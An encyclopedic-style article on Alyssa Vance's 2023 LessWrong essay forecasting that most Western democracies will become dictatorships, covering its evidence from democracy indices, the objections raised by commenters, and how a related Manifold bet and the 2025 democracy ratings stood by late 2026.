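# "The Dictatorship Problem": Alyssa Vance's 2023 forecast that most Western democracies will become dictatorships

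## What the post predicts and the case it makes

*The Dictatorship Problem* is an essay by Alyssa Vance, an engineer and entrepreneur, published on the web forum LessWrong on 11 June 2023. Vance forecasts that most Western democracies will probably become fascist dictatorships within ten years. The essay drew many comments, many of them sceptical. By July 2026 it had 36 points from readers' votes, a modest score on a site where the most popular posts get several hundred.

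LessWrong began in 2009 as a group blog about how to reason well, and much of the discussion there is now about the risks from AI. Its members mostly stay away from current politics. The habit goes back to *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, a 2007 essay by the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. The essay compares political arguments to soldiers, because once people know which side they are on, they feel bound to support every argument for it and attack every argument against it. Yudkowsky did not ask readers to be apolitical, but he advised them to illustrate points about science or rationality with examples from outside contemporary politics, and points about politics itself with a historical example such as Louis XVI.

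Vance opens by agreeing that politics impairs clear thinking, that online debate is largely people yelling, and that most well-known political issues are not "neglected", the forum's word for problems that get little attention relative to their size. Vance asks for an exception because the trend, like the COVID pandemic, seemed to Vance so disruptive to ordinary Western life that even people who would rather not talk about politics would have to deal with it. Vance does not argue that the rise of the far right was neglected, a claim that would have been hard to defend in 2023.

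Vance's background is in technology, not political science. According to the guest biography for *Can the economy grow indefinitely?* (2022), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, Vance founded three companies, served as executive director of the World Transhumanist Association, and was the first employee of Apprente, which built conversational AI for McDonald's drive-throughs. Vance also ran Long Term World Improvement, a mailing list for people trying to work out what the coming decades would look like. The dictatorship forecast reflects that interest, and Vance presents it as a personal opinion, not on behalf of any movement or organisation.

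### What would count as a fascist dictatorship

Vance concedes that people on every side of an argument call their opponents fascists, so the essay starts with two definitions of fascism. The first, from Wikipedia, describes a far-right, ultranationalist movement with a dictatorial leader, a centralised autocracy, militarism, forcible suppression of opponents, a belief in natural hierarchy, and tight control of society and the economy. In Vance's own informal definition, a fascist state holds no meaningful elections, ignores civil liberties and property rights, and persecutes dissidents, the political opposition, minorities and intellectuals. Its ideology is nationalist, populist (claiming to speak for the true people against a corrupt elite), socially conservative and hostile to minority groups. Vance includes the ideology to separate fascism from Stalinism, which Vance thinks is equally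 worth fearing in principle but had no political influence in 2023.

The informal definition omits militarism and the regimented economy, which makes it easier for a twenty-first-century government to qualify. Vance still wants the word to mean a radical change in the basic form of government, and says explicitly that a state does not qualify just by making immigration hard or banning Bitcoin.

A country can therefore have a far-right government and remain a democracy. In 2023, Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, came from a party with roots in Mussolini's movement, but Italians could still vote that party out. In a full dictatorship, elections either do not happen or cannot change who governs. Political scientists place hybrid regimes between democracy and full dictatorship. In a hybrid regime, opposition parties contest elections that the government has tilted in its own favour.

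The forecast can be read strictly, as a claim about countries with no meaningful elections by 2033, or loosely, as a claim about countries well on the way there. The essay offers Narendra Modi's India, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Turkey and Viktor Orbán's Hungary as the typical recent cases of populist authoritarianism. When a commenter pointed out that all three still held contested elections, Vance answered that observers widely class them as hybrid regimes, where state interference all but guarantees the result, and that such regimes usually harden into full dictatorships instead of losing power at the polls. Vance cited Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Nicaragua and Iran as examples. Vance later accepted the loose reading by agreeing that a betting question on Manifold, *Will the majority of Western democracies cease to be de facto democratic*, was a fair statement of the forecast. That question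 counts hybrid regimes as well as authoritarian ones.

The essay also gives no numerical probability. Vance calls the outcome "quite likely" and "the most likely overall outcome", and denies that it is a tail risk, meaning an improbable disaster that deserves attention only because it would be so bad. This wording naturally suggests a probability above one half. The essay doesn't list which Western countries might become dictatorships, or in what order.

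### Why Vance does not expect things to stay as they are

Vance also thinks people dismiss the danger because they make two mistakes about forecasting. The first is to assume that there is nothing to worry about because things are basically fine and will not turn bad next week. Vance replies that a slow trend with nothing to stop it produces a very different world after a few decades. The second is to assume that the collapse of Western democracy would be too strange to happen. Vance replies that the lives of rich, educated Westerners are already very strange by historical standards, since most people who ever lived under a settled government were peasants, and that no law of nature requires this way of life to continue.

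Vance then argues that because modern societies depend on growth and innovation, nobody can coherently forecast that everything will stay the same "including the derivatives", meaning the rates of change. A quantity that changes at a steady rate *r* shifts by *r* × *t* over *t* years, so its level and its rate can both stay the same only if *r* is zero.

Vance had explained the idea at more length on the Clearer Thinking podcast. A differential equation relates the state of a system to how fast it is changing. A baby is small but grows fast, so it doesn't stay small for long. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year doubles roughly every 23 years and becomes about nineteen times as large in a century, with side effects nobody planned for. Pensions and stock prices are based on the expectation of continued growth, so stopping it would also disrupt society. Vance said that most people imagine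 their retirement with today's technology and politics, and don't notice that this conflicts with their belief in progress.

This is a good argument against complacency, but it gives much less support to the forecast of dictatorship, because a society that has to change might become freer, poorer, or just different. Predicting the direction of change requires evidence about politics, and Vance begins with three attempts to measure democracy.

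### The three indices

Freedom House, an American non-profit, scores every country out of 100 each year on political rights and civil liberties. Its analysts award points on questions such as whether elections are fair, the press is free and courts are independent, then classify each country as Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm in the same group as *The Economist*, publishes the Democracy Index, which rates 167 countries and territories from 0 to 10. The rating draws on 60 indicators in five categories, according to the description quoted in *Will the United States degrade into a 'Hybrid Regime'*, a question on the betting site Manifold. Countries that score above 8 are full democracies, those between 6 and 8 are flawed democracies, those between 4 and 6 are hybrid regimes, and those below 4 are authoritarian, according to another Manifold question,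 *What would be Burkina Faso classified as in The Economist Democracy Index*. The United States fell from a full to a flawed democracy in 2016.

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) is a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. It asks several thousand country experts detailed questions, then uses a statistical model to combine their answers and correct for experts who grade more harshly than others. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, limits on the executive and the protection of individual rights. The project scores election-specific indicators only in years with a national vote, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies with US decline unprecedented*, so part of any rating can lag behind events.

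All of these ratings rely on judgement. Scott Alexander, a blogger whose writing on populist leaders Vance recommends, thinks most accusations that the ratings are biased are fairly weak. But he writes in *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* that the ratings depend too heavily on expert opinion to persuade a sceptic.

All three democracy indices that Vance cites showed a decline in 2023. Vance reproduces a Freedom House graph under the heading "democracy under siege" and a Democracy Index chart with what Vance calls a sharp decline over the previous decade, though commenters disputed how sharp it was. A third chart, from V-Dem, counts the countries moving toward democracy and toward autocracy. Around the end of the Cold War, far more were moving toward democracy. By the 2020s far more were moving toward autocracy, and the gap was even wider when countries were weighted by population. Some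 scholars call this the third wave of autocratization. V-Dem uses "autocratization" for any move toward autocracy, whatever the starting point.

Three separate teams using different methods agree on the direction of the trend, which is some evidence that they are right. But their figures mostly cover the whole world, and the forecast is about the West. To apply them to the West, Vance needs to explain how an established democracy ends and give a reason to think Western countries are vulnerable to this.

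### From populist movement to captured state

Military coups, Vance writes, mostly strike very poor countries such as Mali and Sudan. Better-established ones go by way of democratic backsliding, in which leaders who won office legitimately take democracy apart bit by bit. Vance describes four stages:

1. A charismatic figure builds a populist movement against the existing political system and its elites.
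2. Ordinary people grow dissatisfied with the government of the day, perhaps over corruption, scandal, a weak economy or a hostile press.
3. They vote for the new movement at the next election, and it wins fairly.
4. Once in office, the new leaders use the state to give themselves one electoral advantage after another. They redraw districts, take over the media, punish opponents, and purge or abolish courts, electoral commissions and local governments that might check them, until no democracy is left.

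Nothing illegal has to happen before the fourth stage, and even then each step may look small. Vance also explains why the old politicians fail to stop the process. In a typical post-war democracy, the leaders of rival parties disagree about policy but belong to one elite with shared norms, including some attachment to human rights and the rule of law. A populist victory replaces them with people who came up outside that elite's institutions and do not share its norms.

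Few specialists would dispute this outline. El-Hage, Jamal and Piaggio (2026), writing for the *Journal of Democracy*, describe the same pattern of packed courts, legal harassment of opponents and electoral competition "tilted just enough" to make a change of government unlikely. They add that it can be hard to tell from composite indices when a democracy breaks down. If they are right, a country could be some way into the fourth stage before its score crossed a threshold.

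Either the left or the right can take this route. Vance mentions Huey Long, who dominated Louisiana as governor around 1930, and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela as left-wing populist authoritarians. But Vance saw a strong trend to the right, toward a "cultural populism" that defines the true people as the native members of the nation and treats immigrants, criminals, minorities and cosmopolitan elites as outsiders.

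Vance concludes from a chart of how populists leave office that they last far longer than other leaders and rarely lose elections once in power, contrary to the common expectation that voters will throw them out after seeing them govern. The chart probably comes from a study by Jordan Kyle and Yascha Mounk for the Tony Blair Institute. Kyle and Mounk identified 46 populist leaders or parties that had held power in 33 democratic countries since 1990, according to the Wilson Center's *Populism and Democracy*. Those populists stayed in office for six and a half years on average, against three for other leaders, as Democracy Digest's *Staying power* reports, and they were nearly five times as likely to last more than a decade. Only 34 per cent left because they lost a free and fair election or respected a term limit. Long tenure might come from popularity as well as from a rigged system, and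 commenters read the chart less gloomily than Vance did. Still, the figures weaken the case for relying on the next election to remove populists.

Vance's other evidence about voters comes from the World Values Survey, which has put the same questions to people in dozens of countries since the 1980s. One question is about having "a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections". In most countries a large minority, and in some a majority, called this a good way to run things. These answers suggest that support for dictators is more common than educated people tend to assume. Approving of such a leader in a survey is very different from voting to end elections, but Vance's argument depends only on enough voters being untroubled by an authoritarian candidate who looks like the lesser evil.

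### Why Vance thinks no country is immune

Most of the democracies that had moved furthest toward dictatorship by 2023 were small or poor, but Vance treats the belief that richer and older ones are safe as a kind of national vanity. Vance argues that the internet now carries political movements across borders, and that from Sweden to Brazil, working-class voters have moved to nationalist parties while educated voters have moved left. The barriers that individual countries relied on have also begun to fail, one after another.

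In France, supporters of the other parties customarily combined in a "republican front" to keep the National Front, now the National Rally, out of office. By 2023 that custom had broken down and the party was large and mainstream. Italy's post-war constitution banned the fascist party, but former fascists regrouped almost at once as the Italian Social Movement, under a man who had served in Mussolini's government. The movement's successor, the Brothers of Italy, had since become the largest party in parliament. Similarly, in Belgium, the banned Vlaams Blok returned as Vlaams Belang. Vance comments that a constitution has no force unless the people with power believe in it.

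Germany had tried to build a "defensive democracy" that could resist extremists. The Alternative for Germany (AfD) was nevertheless second in the polls in mid-2023, while under official surveillance as a suspected extremist movement. Every other party refused to govern with it. Swedish parties once maintained the same kind of *cordon sanitaire* around the Sweden Democrats, but abandoned it as that party's vote share grew.

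Vance also points to countries that observers had considered immune. A 2017 article explained why Spain had no large far-right party; within about a year Vox had broken through, and Vance expected it to join the government after the July 2023 election. Portugal's Chega was polling at a record high. In Chile, long known for moderate politics, José Antonio Kast, whom Vance calls a fascist, won 44 per cent of the presidential vote in 2021. Vance allows that each country has its own story, such as the leaked speech that ruined Hungary's Socialist prime minister Ferenc Gyurcsány or the air crash that killed Poland's president in 2010, but still sees a general trend.

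These cases show that far-right parties can grow anywhere and that neither custom nor law has reliably kept them small. Such growth takes a country to the third of Vance's four stages. Vance says little in the essay about whether Marine Le Pen or Giorgia Meloni would go on to the fourth. In the comments, Vance pointed to the great powers of the French presidency and to an article on how Le Pen might use them to gain almost unlimited control.

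### The United States

In a section on the United States, Vance says that Donald Trump tried to overthrow democracy and that his efforts are well documented, but grants that they failed and that many dire predictions about his first term did not come true. The case for expecting worse begins with the electoral position. Joe Biden had carried Wisconsin, the state that decided the 2020 election, by only about half a percentage point, and had since become less popular. The maps for the House, the Senate and the Electoral College all favoured Republicans enough to give them full control of government on a minority of the vote.

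The Republican Party had also changed. Immediately after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, two-thirds of Republican congressmen voted to overturn the 2020 election result, and most of Trump's rivals for the next nomination strongly supported his conduct. Vance therefore thought the danger would outlast Trump. Many sceptical Republicans in Congress had retired in 2018 and 2022, and loyal ones had taken their seats. Most of the officials who had restrained Trump in his first term had resigned or lost their jobs.

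Vance made firmer predictions about a second Trump term. Trump would use Schedule F, a job category that strips career civil servants of their protection from dismissal, to purge the civil service, law enforcement and the military. He would take the United States out of NATO and withdraw its promise of nuclear protection for allies. That would probably lead to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the spread of nuclear weapons, and instability on a scale not seen since 1945. The claim about Taiwan is less solid than those about the vote in Congress or the margin in Wisconsin, which anyone could check, because it is a forecast about China that depends on a forecast about Trump. Vance thought it fairly likely that Republicans would regain power in 2024 and very likely that they would do so at some point in the decade.

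Vance has little sympathy for "woke" ideas but thinks they have too few supporters to produce a left-wing dictatorship in a democracy. In polling on how Americans would vote in a hypothetical multi-party system, 24 per cent chose a Trumpist nationalist party and 8 per cent a left-wing party aligned with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Californians, among the most Democratic voters in the country, had rejected affirmative action by a wide margin. On this view, a movement of highly educated people can influence institutions but cannot easily win the elections that the four-stage route requires.

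### How bad a milder dictator would be

Vance accepts that most of the new strongmen are not Hitler, and that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were unusually terrible even among dictators with radical ideologies, but argues that a dictator can do great harm without being as bad as they were. Francisco Franco's regime killed some 50,000 people after it had won the Spanish Civil War, and Spain's prison population rose from about 12,000 in 1933 to 280,000 in 1940. For Augusto Pinochet's Chile, Vance quotes totals of 2,279 people executed and 40,018 tortured, though the same passage contradicts the second figure by putting all victims of abuse at around 30,000.

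The third example is Erdoğan's Turkey. After the failed coup of 2016, the authorities detained about 160,000 people for questioning and formally arrested more than 77,000 of them. The government also dismissed over 130,000 public servants by emergency decree, including nearly 6,000 academics. Of the three countries, Vance elsewhere classes only Turkey as a hybrid regime, so on Vance's own evidence, repression on this scale can happen while a country still holds elections. Vance also argues that dictators tend to get harsher as they remove liberals from high office, citing China's shift from "reform and opening up" to the mass repression in Xinjiang.

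### What the post asks of readers

*The Dictatorship Problem* predicts that most Western democracies will become dictatorships, but Vance asks very little of readers. Vance wants them to be aware of the trend, factor it into their plans, and do their best to mitigate its effects or work around them. A short passage explains why the trend should also concern readers who work on AI. Vance does not say which plans should change or how, and proposes no law, candidate, organisation or campaign to support.

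## The objections in the comments and the replies to them

Most readers who commented on *The Dictatorship Problem* agreed that far-right parties were growing, and several shared Vance's alarm. But they thought it went too far in claiming that most Western democracies would probably be dictatorships by 2033. The most damaging reply used simple subtraction on figures from the Democracy Index, one of the three indices Vance had cited as evidence of decline.

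### How fast democracy was declining

Western Europe's average score on the index fell by 0.08 points, from 8.44 in 2012 to 8.36 in 2022. One commenter calculated that another decade of decline at that rate would bring the region to 8.28, Britain's score at the time. The world average had fallen faster, by 0.23 points, so the commenter also projected Western Europe's decline at that rate and at multiples of it.

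| Decline over the next decade | Western Europe's score | Comparison with 2022 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Same as its last decade (0.08) | 8.28 | Level with the United Kingdom |
| Same as the world's (0.23) | 8.13 | Just above France |
| Twice the world's | 7.90 | Just above the United States |
| Three times the world's | 7.67 | Just above Belgium |
| Six times the world's | 6.98 | About level with Poland and India |
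| Ten times the world's | 6.06 | Above Peru, Ukraine and Mexico |

Even in the last row, the region's score stays just above 6, the threshold below which a regime counts as hybrid. The commenter thought a sudden tenfold acceleration was a tail risk, and it still would not produce the outcome Vance had called most likely.

Another reader extended the Freedom House lines in the same way and found that after ten years there would be five fewer free countries and seven more unfree ones, out of 195. This reader thought that would be very bad, but nothing like a fascist turn across the West. The reader also used Vance's argument against national exceptionalism to dispute the forecast. If Western countries are no different from the others, the world's slow trend should apply to them as well.

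Vance's chart of the Democracy Index made the decline look steeper than it was, because its vertical axis did not start at zero. On the full scale, the fall in the world average from about 5.55 to 5.3 is slight, and both scores are in the "hybrid regime" range. Someone replied that small changes can matter in an average of 167 countries. That is true, since a fall of 0.23 points in the average means a total loss of about 38 points, enough for fifteen countries to lose two and a half points each.

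Most of Western Europe's decline comes from Turkey, which the index includes in the region. Turkey lost 1.41 points between 2012 and 2022, more than four-fifths of the region's total decline. The other twenty countries lost about 0.01 points each on average, so outside Turkey there was almost no decline to extrapolate. But a country can also become much less democratic while the regional average hardly moves, as Turkey did.

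A regional average is an awkward test of a forecast about *most* countries. If 11 of the 21 fell from the regional average to 5.9, just inside the hybrid band, and the rest did not change, the average would still be about 7.1, well above the commenter's last row. Even so, that would be a fall of 1.3 points, sixteen times that of the previous decade, so the objection still holds after this correction. The choice of average also matters. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) weights countries by population and puts democracy for the average citizen of Western Europe and North America at its lowest level in fifty years, mainly because of the United States.

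V-Dem's chart of countries moving toward democracy or autocracy does not show how far they move. A commenter pointed out that after a burst of democratisation like the one after the Soviet collapse, even a minor slide back would produce a large spike on such a chart. The same commenter then looked at V-Dem's report and thought that something worrying was going on after all.

### Why the trend would continue

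Other critics asked what was driving the trend. One complained that Vance had shown a rising trend but offered no causal model of why dictatorship should be the default outcome. The critic said that people who fear advanced AI have specific reasons to expect harm from it, beyond its growing abilities. A defender of the post replied that the two cases are more alike than the critic suggested, and that worry makes sense because everyone knows from history that dictatorships are terrible and fascism is trending upward.

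The critic agreed that it makes sense to worry, and was willing to believe that people like the forum's readers underestimate the danger, but said Vance had claimed much more than that. The critic saw no argument that fascist dictatorship is a "stable attractor", a condition that countries slide into and then stay in, and added that most countries that started much closer to it had not become fascist dictatorships after a couple of decades.

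One commenter objected that Vance's argument about derivatives rested on simply assuming that the rate of change, rather than the level, would stay constant. The commenter thought the level of autocracy in most countries was steady over long periods, with occasional shocks and constant small fluctuations, and that the West was probably going through one of those fluctuations. Only the historical record, not the argument about derivatives, can settle which view is right.

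Readers pointed to several recent setbacks for the populist right. In the American midterm elections of 2022, high inflation and an unpopular Democratic president should have helped the Republicans. Instead the Democrats gained a Senate seat, lost few seats in the House, and in the swing states defeated candidates for governor and attorney general who had run on denying the 2020 result. Europe's far right had surged after 2015 but seemed to be in retreat just before the pandemic. Britain's Conservatives had experimented with populism under Boris Johnson and were now polling disastrously, which suggested that populists who fail to deliver may lose support like other politicians.

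Vance's four stages do describe a mechanism, but they begin with a new movement, and some of the essay's own examples look like old parties growing slowly. France's far right already had a large share of the vote 35 years earlier, and Marine Le Pen is the daughter of her party's founder. Vance's graph for Italy starts in 2008, which can make the movement look new, but the far right already held 110 of the 630 seats in the lower house in 1994.

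Several commenters supplied causes of their own:

- **A sense of decline.** Working-class people, and some professionals, feel that they are falling behind others even while absolute wealth rises. People who feel insecure care less about equality and want the good old days back.
- **Easier organising.** Authoritarian views may always have been popular, and modern communications let ordinary people who hold them find each other.
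- **Selection of extremists.** Voters who want a genuine opponent of the establishment tend to end up with an extremist, because moderates who want change usually work inside the system.
- **Constitutional hardball.** The book *How Democracies Die* uses this term for politicians who obey the written rules while breaking more and more unwritten ones. The commenter's American examples were the routine use of the filibuster, repeated showdowns over the debt ceiling, and the fights over Supreme Court seats.
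- **The balance of force.** If citizens with rifles can't resist a state with fighter jets, democracy depends on the convictions of officials and soldiers, and those can change. Another reader replied that rebels only need to make repression too painful to continue, and that part of the army might refuse to fight its own people.

How long the trend is likely to last depends on which of these explanations is right, since discontent about living standards might pass in better times but the internet will remain. Nobody in the thread tested the explanations against one another, so the forecast still lacked a reason to expect the trend to last ten years, let alone speed up.

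### Whether backsliding ends in dictatorship

One sceptic thought it reasonable to expect nationalist parties to win power in many places, but outlandish to expect them all to abolish meaningful elections. That seemed to require something like the Spanish Civil War across Europe and North America. Even the three leaders Vance had presented as typical, Erdoğan, Modi and Orbán, faced opponents who could win. Opposition parties controlled the capital cities in all three countries, and Modi's party had just lost a major state election in Karnataka.

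The argument about Turkey was the most detailed. Vance maintained that Erdoğan always wins, through mass arrests, media censorship and "sending his most popular opponent to prison". Two commenters corrected the last point. Ekrem İmamoğlu had been convicted of insulting public officials, but in June 2023 he was still mayor of Istanbul while the appeal courts considered his case, and he had just run as a vice-presidential candidate. Erdoğan had won that election by only 52 per cent to 48. Before the vote, the betting site Betfair had put his chances at 30 to 35 per cent, and nobody would offer similar odds on Vladimir Putin. Erdoğan's party had lost its majority in parliament and depended on a nationalist party that used to be an enemy.

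Where a ruler censors the press, even a close election may be unfair, since the censorship may have provided the winning margin. But a close result does count against Vance's claim that state interference in such countries all but guarantees victory. The Democracy Index also supports only part of Vance's list. In 2022 it rated Turkey (4.35) a hybrid regime, but India (7.04) and Hungary (6.64) flawed democracies.

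Another commenter doubted that the forecast could come true within a decade, partly because of how long a leader needs to build a dictatorship. Erdoğan came to power in 2003, aged 49, and took twenty years to bring Turkey to its 2023 state. Putin started at 47 and Chávez at 45. The commenter concluded that a candidate who starts at 75 is unlikely to complete the process.

Vance's main defence was that hybrid regimes usually become full dictatorships. One reader suspected a selection effect, because people talk less about rulers who lost power, and checked the Democracy Index for 2012 and 2022. The reader found that a fair share of the hybrid regimes had become authoritarian and that only Singapore, Sri Lanka and Albania had become flawed democracies. The full count is less favourable to Vance, because most of the hybrid regimes stayed hybrid. Of the 37 in the 2012 index, 12 were authoritarian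 in 2022, three were flawed democracies and 22 were still hybrid. Some of the 12, such as Egypt and Libya, had only briefly moved up into the hybrid category after the Arab Spring.

The most ambitious argument for the safety of Western democracies came from *The Dictator's Handbook*, by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith. Its central idea is that every ruler depends on a "winning coalition", the people whose support the ruler needs. A ruler with a small coalition can buy its loyalty with private rewards. As the coalition grows, the money must be split among more people, and it becomes cheaper to please everyone with public goods.

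The book illustrates this with an imaginary country of 100 people and a national income of $100,000. If the coalition has two members and taxes take half the income, each member gets $25,000. Every extra member lowers the tax rate by half a percentage point, raises national income by 1 per cent, and shifts another 2 per cent of spending to public goods. With ten members, the private reward falls to about $4,200 each. Members of a large coalition therefore get most of their benefits from public goods. They have little to gain by helping a leader shrink the coalition, and they might lose their own places in it.

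One commenter concluded from this that no democracy with a broad enough coalition has ever become a dictatorship unless a foreign power conquered it or it went bankrupt. Another reader looked for this claim in the book and didn't find it. Weimar Germany was the obvious counterexample, but the commenter replied that reparations and the Depression had bankrupted it. A third reader recalled, without a source, that American loans had more than covered the reparations. The rule is very hard to refute because it has an exception for bankruptcy and no stated size at which a coalition counts as broad enough.

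France is harder to dismiss. In May 1958 a revolt by the army in Algeria brought down the Fourth Republic, and parliament let Charles de Gaulle rule by decree for six months while his government wrote a new constitution. A commenter called this a coup followed by a dictatorship and asked what threshold France had failed to reach, but nobody answered. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, a later LessWrong post, calls the same events a "quasi-legal regime change" and warns that the reassuring record of stable democracies consists of few independent observations. It adds the examples of Argentina, which was among the world's richest countries before its long run of coups, and Chile, which was a stable democracy until 1973. France went straight back to contested elections, so 1958 is poor evidence for lasting dictatorship, but it does show that a country with a long democratic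 history can still have a crisis.

The theory also assumes that people know their own interests. As one reader objected, voters can wrongly believe that a dictatorship would serve them better, and they can't vote again after seeing the result.

### How far to trust the measurements

Some critics questioned whether democracy was declining. One, citing the writer Richard Hanania, considered Freedom House so politically biased that quoting it on democracy was close to circular. Another said that democracy indices, like the Doomsday Clock, were subjective scores set by increasingly left-leaning academics. This commenter also objected that the indices count things other than democracy, such as the rights of women and minorities, and mentioned a paper that used re-election rates and found no global backsliding.

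The description fits *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2023), by the political scientists Little and Meng, who had posted their draft online that January. They looked for signs of decline that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as how well incumbents do in elections. If leaders around the world were successfully rigging the system, they should be winning more often. Little and Meng found "little evidence" of a global decline over the past decade, which is slightly weaker than the commenter's "no evidence".

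*Measuring Democratic Backsliding* suggests two explanations for the gap between its results and the expert ratings. The experts may be biased, or leaders may have switched to subtler methods that the objective measures miss. The published version (2024) concedes that the world could be getting less democratic "exclusively in ways that require subjective judgment to detect", but argues that existing evidence does not justify concluding that it is.

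V-Dem's researchers replied that the answer depends heavily on how one defines and measures democracy. On Freedom House's scale, for instance, a government that harasses journalists can lose points for civil liberties even if it doesn't win elections by a wider margin. Little and Meng (2024), in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, note that all sides agree some countries are backsliding. The dispute is about whether the world as a whole is backsliding.

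The subtler methods are the ones in Vance's fourth stage, so an objective measure could easily miss the early part of that stage. But if the methods work, incumbents should eventually stop losing elections, which the measure would detect. The commenter who raised the paper thought the wider debate pointed to real but modest backsliding. The commenter also suggested that elections stayed close in places like Poland and Turkey because the more undemocratically a party behaves, the more voters it repels and the more its opponents unite against it.

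Vance's chart of how populists leave office also had problems. A reader added the populists who reached term limits to those who lost free and fair elections, and found that together they outnumbered any other group. The chart put all populists still in office in one bar, whether they had been in power for one year or twenty-five. The underlying list oddly included Joko Widodo of Indonesia and Junichiro Koizumi of Japan, and the reader joked that such a broad definition might also cover Tony Blair, whose institute had published the list.

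### Which side is the threat

Vance treated right-wing authoritarianism as the only serious danger, but some commenters thought the left was at least as dangerous. They said it controlled universities, social media companies and much of the state. One cited Canada's use of the Emergencies Act in 2022 against the "Freedom Convoy", a protest by truckers, and said the government had frozen the bank accounts of people who had only donated money. When asked for evidence, the commenter could not say for certain that donors' accounts had been frozen, but argued that freezing any accounts without a court hearing was a dangerous precedent.

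Vance replied that most highly educated people lean left but very few are Stalinists, and that hard-line communists don't win a serious share of the vote in any developed country. Vance agreed that there were many "crazy professors" but said that "universities aren't states", since they can't shoot people, jail them or seize their houses, and they depend on governments for money.

Critics answered that a dictatorship doesn't need popular support. The Bolsheviks were unpopular in Russia in February 1917 but ruled it as a dictatorship by 1920, and Augusto Pinochet took power without winning an election. Other readers pointed out that a war and a revolution had helped the Bolsheviks. While a democracy functions, the usual way to gain power is still to win votes, which favours Vance's side of the argument.

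A narrower criticism was that Democrats were also weakening the rules. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had urged the Biden administration to ignore a court ruling on the abortion pill mifepristone, and one commenter warned that a future Trump administration could quote her to justify ignoring the courts. Another defended her, arguing that the ruling itself was oppressive. Days before Vance's post, federal prosecutors had charged Trump with mishandling classified documents. One reader proposed a taboo on arresting serious presidential candidates unless about 80 per cent of the public agreed, arguing that future presidents would otherwise prosecute their rivals. The reply was that a would-be dictator would ignore the taboo, and that backing down would reward people for threatening violence.

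The 2020 election divided readers more sharply. One objected that Vance had called Trump's efforts an attempt to overthrow democracy without showing that the election was sound. This reader pointed to unusually widespread postal voting, a count that went on for days, and many reports of suspicious behaviour. Another answered that the pandemic explained the postal votes, that both parties had good reason to stop the other from cheating, and that Trump had announced in advance that he could lose only through fraud. His own officials had failed to prove fraud while they were still in power. The courts had also rejected dozens of his side's lawsuits, so Vance's view was well supported, but the essay did nothing to persuade readers who already believed the election was unsound.

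A commenter who lived among conservatives said the people around them fully held that opposite belief: they thought the authoritarian revolution had already happened and the stolen election proved it. The commenter was torn, because Americans on both sides had probably been sounding the alarm since 1781, often with good reason, and "it just keeps not happening". The commenter thought any account of dictatorship that could not explain this was missing something important.

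### The deleted comment and the readers Vance persuaded

LessWrong lets some authors moderate the comments on their own posts, and Vance deleted a critical one. A reader who had seen it called it somewhat rude but thought it made reasonable points. The reader's larger complaint was that the site hid the author and text of deleted comments, so a post that attracted no criticism looked the same as one whose author had removed it. Another reader found it ironic that someone warning about dictatorship had a policy of "deleting anything they judge to be counterproductive".

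A site administrator replied that the moderation page showed who had written the deleted comments, then discovered that only administrators could see the names, while everyone else saw "[anonymous]". The administrator changed the code the same day so that the names would appear. The deletion can't have done much to protect the forecast, given how many long and hostile comments Vance left up.

Some readers agreed with the essay, at least in part. One already accepted its thesis but thought it would not convince anyone who didn't, and asked for a new version that replaced words like "fascism" and "democracy" with descriptions of what people do. Another wanted Vance to post it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good. A third was puzzled to have moderately changed their mind, since few of the essay's facts or arguments were new to them, and thought it had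 perhaps worked by challenging an irrational sense that "it couldn't happen here".

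## How the forecast stood in December 2026

Soon after *The Dictatorship Problem* appeared, Chris Billington turned its forecast into a question on Manifold, where people bet play money and the price of a share serves as a probability. The question names 30 Western countries, all rated full or flawed democracies on the Democracy Index at the time. It resolves YES if any edition of the index up to the one for 2033 rates a majority of them (at least 16) as hybrid or authoritarian regimes. Vance endorsed the wording and bet YES.

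The rules favor Vance, since hybrid regimes count toward the forecast and the majority has to last for only one edition, but the forecast is still very hard to meet. Thirteen of the 30 countries were flawed democracies in 2023, including the United States, Italy, Poland and Hungary. Even if all thirteen became hybrid regimes or worse, three full democracies would have to do the same to make a majority.

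According to Manifold, the price was 10 per cent in late April 2025 and 6 per cent six months later. The drop means little, because over that period the number of traders rose only from 89 to 90 and trading volume was only about 80 units of play money.

The bet could resolve NO even if some of what Vance feared came true. Each country counts equally, so the United States, with 343 million people, has the same weight as Iceland. If the United States and 14 other countries became dictatorships, the answer would still be NO. Billington took the definition of the West from the political scientist Samuel Huntington. It excludes Latin America and the Orthodox countries, so Romania's year as a hybrid regime did not affect the bet. Of Vance's three typical cases of populist authoritarianism, only Hungary is on the list. Hybrid regimes of any ideology count towards YES, including left-wing ones, although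 Vance predicted something else.

The most detailed case for NO came from a bettor who thought fascism was a product of the years after the First World War. Radio had suddenly rewarded charismatic politicians, and new parties, with no history to hold them back, adapted to it first. German unemployment reached 24 per cent in 1932. Europe was full of young men with combat experience, and the Russian revolution had frightened moderate voters into tolerating violent anti-communists. The bettor argued that none of this holds today, least of all the youth of the population, since Europe's median age rose from 29 in 1950 to 43 in 2020. The bettor worried instead about stagnation under ageing leaders who resembled Brezhnev more than Hitler.

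This is a strong argument against a repeat of the 1930s, but a weaker one against Vance's four stages, which require only an election victory and a patient government, not street fighting. A bettor on the other side was confident in the long-term trend but thought 2034 was probably too early, because the authoritarian wave in non-English-speaking Europe was 10 to 20 years younger. That bettor expected that only a war could bring it about by then.

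### The ratings for 2025

None of the 30 countries had become a hybrid regime by the 2025 edition of the Economist Intelligence Unit's *Democracy Index*, the latest available. Billington's count after the first year was also zero, with Croatia (6.50) and Hungary (6.72) closest to the threshold of 6. *Democracy Index 2025* reports that seven countries worldwide changed category that year. France, which moved up to full democracy, was the only one on Billington's list.

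V-Dem uses different categories but gives almost the same count. At the end of 2025 it classed 21 of the 30 countries as liberal democracies and eight as electoral democracies, which have free and fair elections but weaker checks on the government. It has classed the remaining country, Hungary, as an electoral autocracy since 2018, five years before Vance's post.

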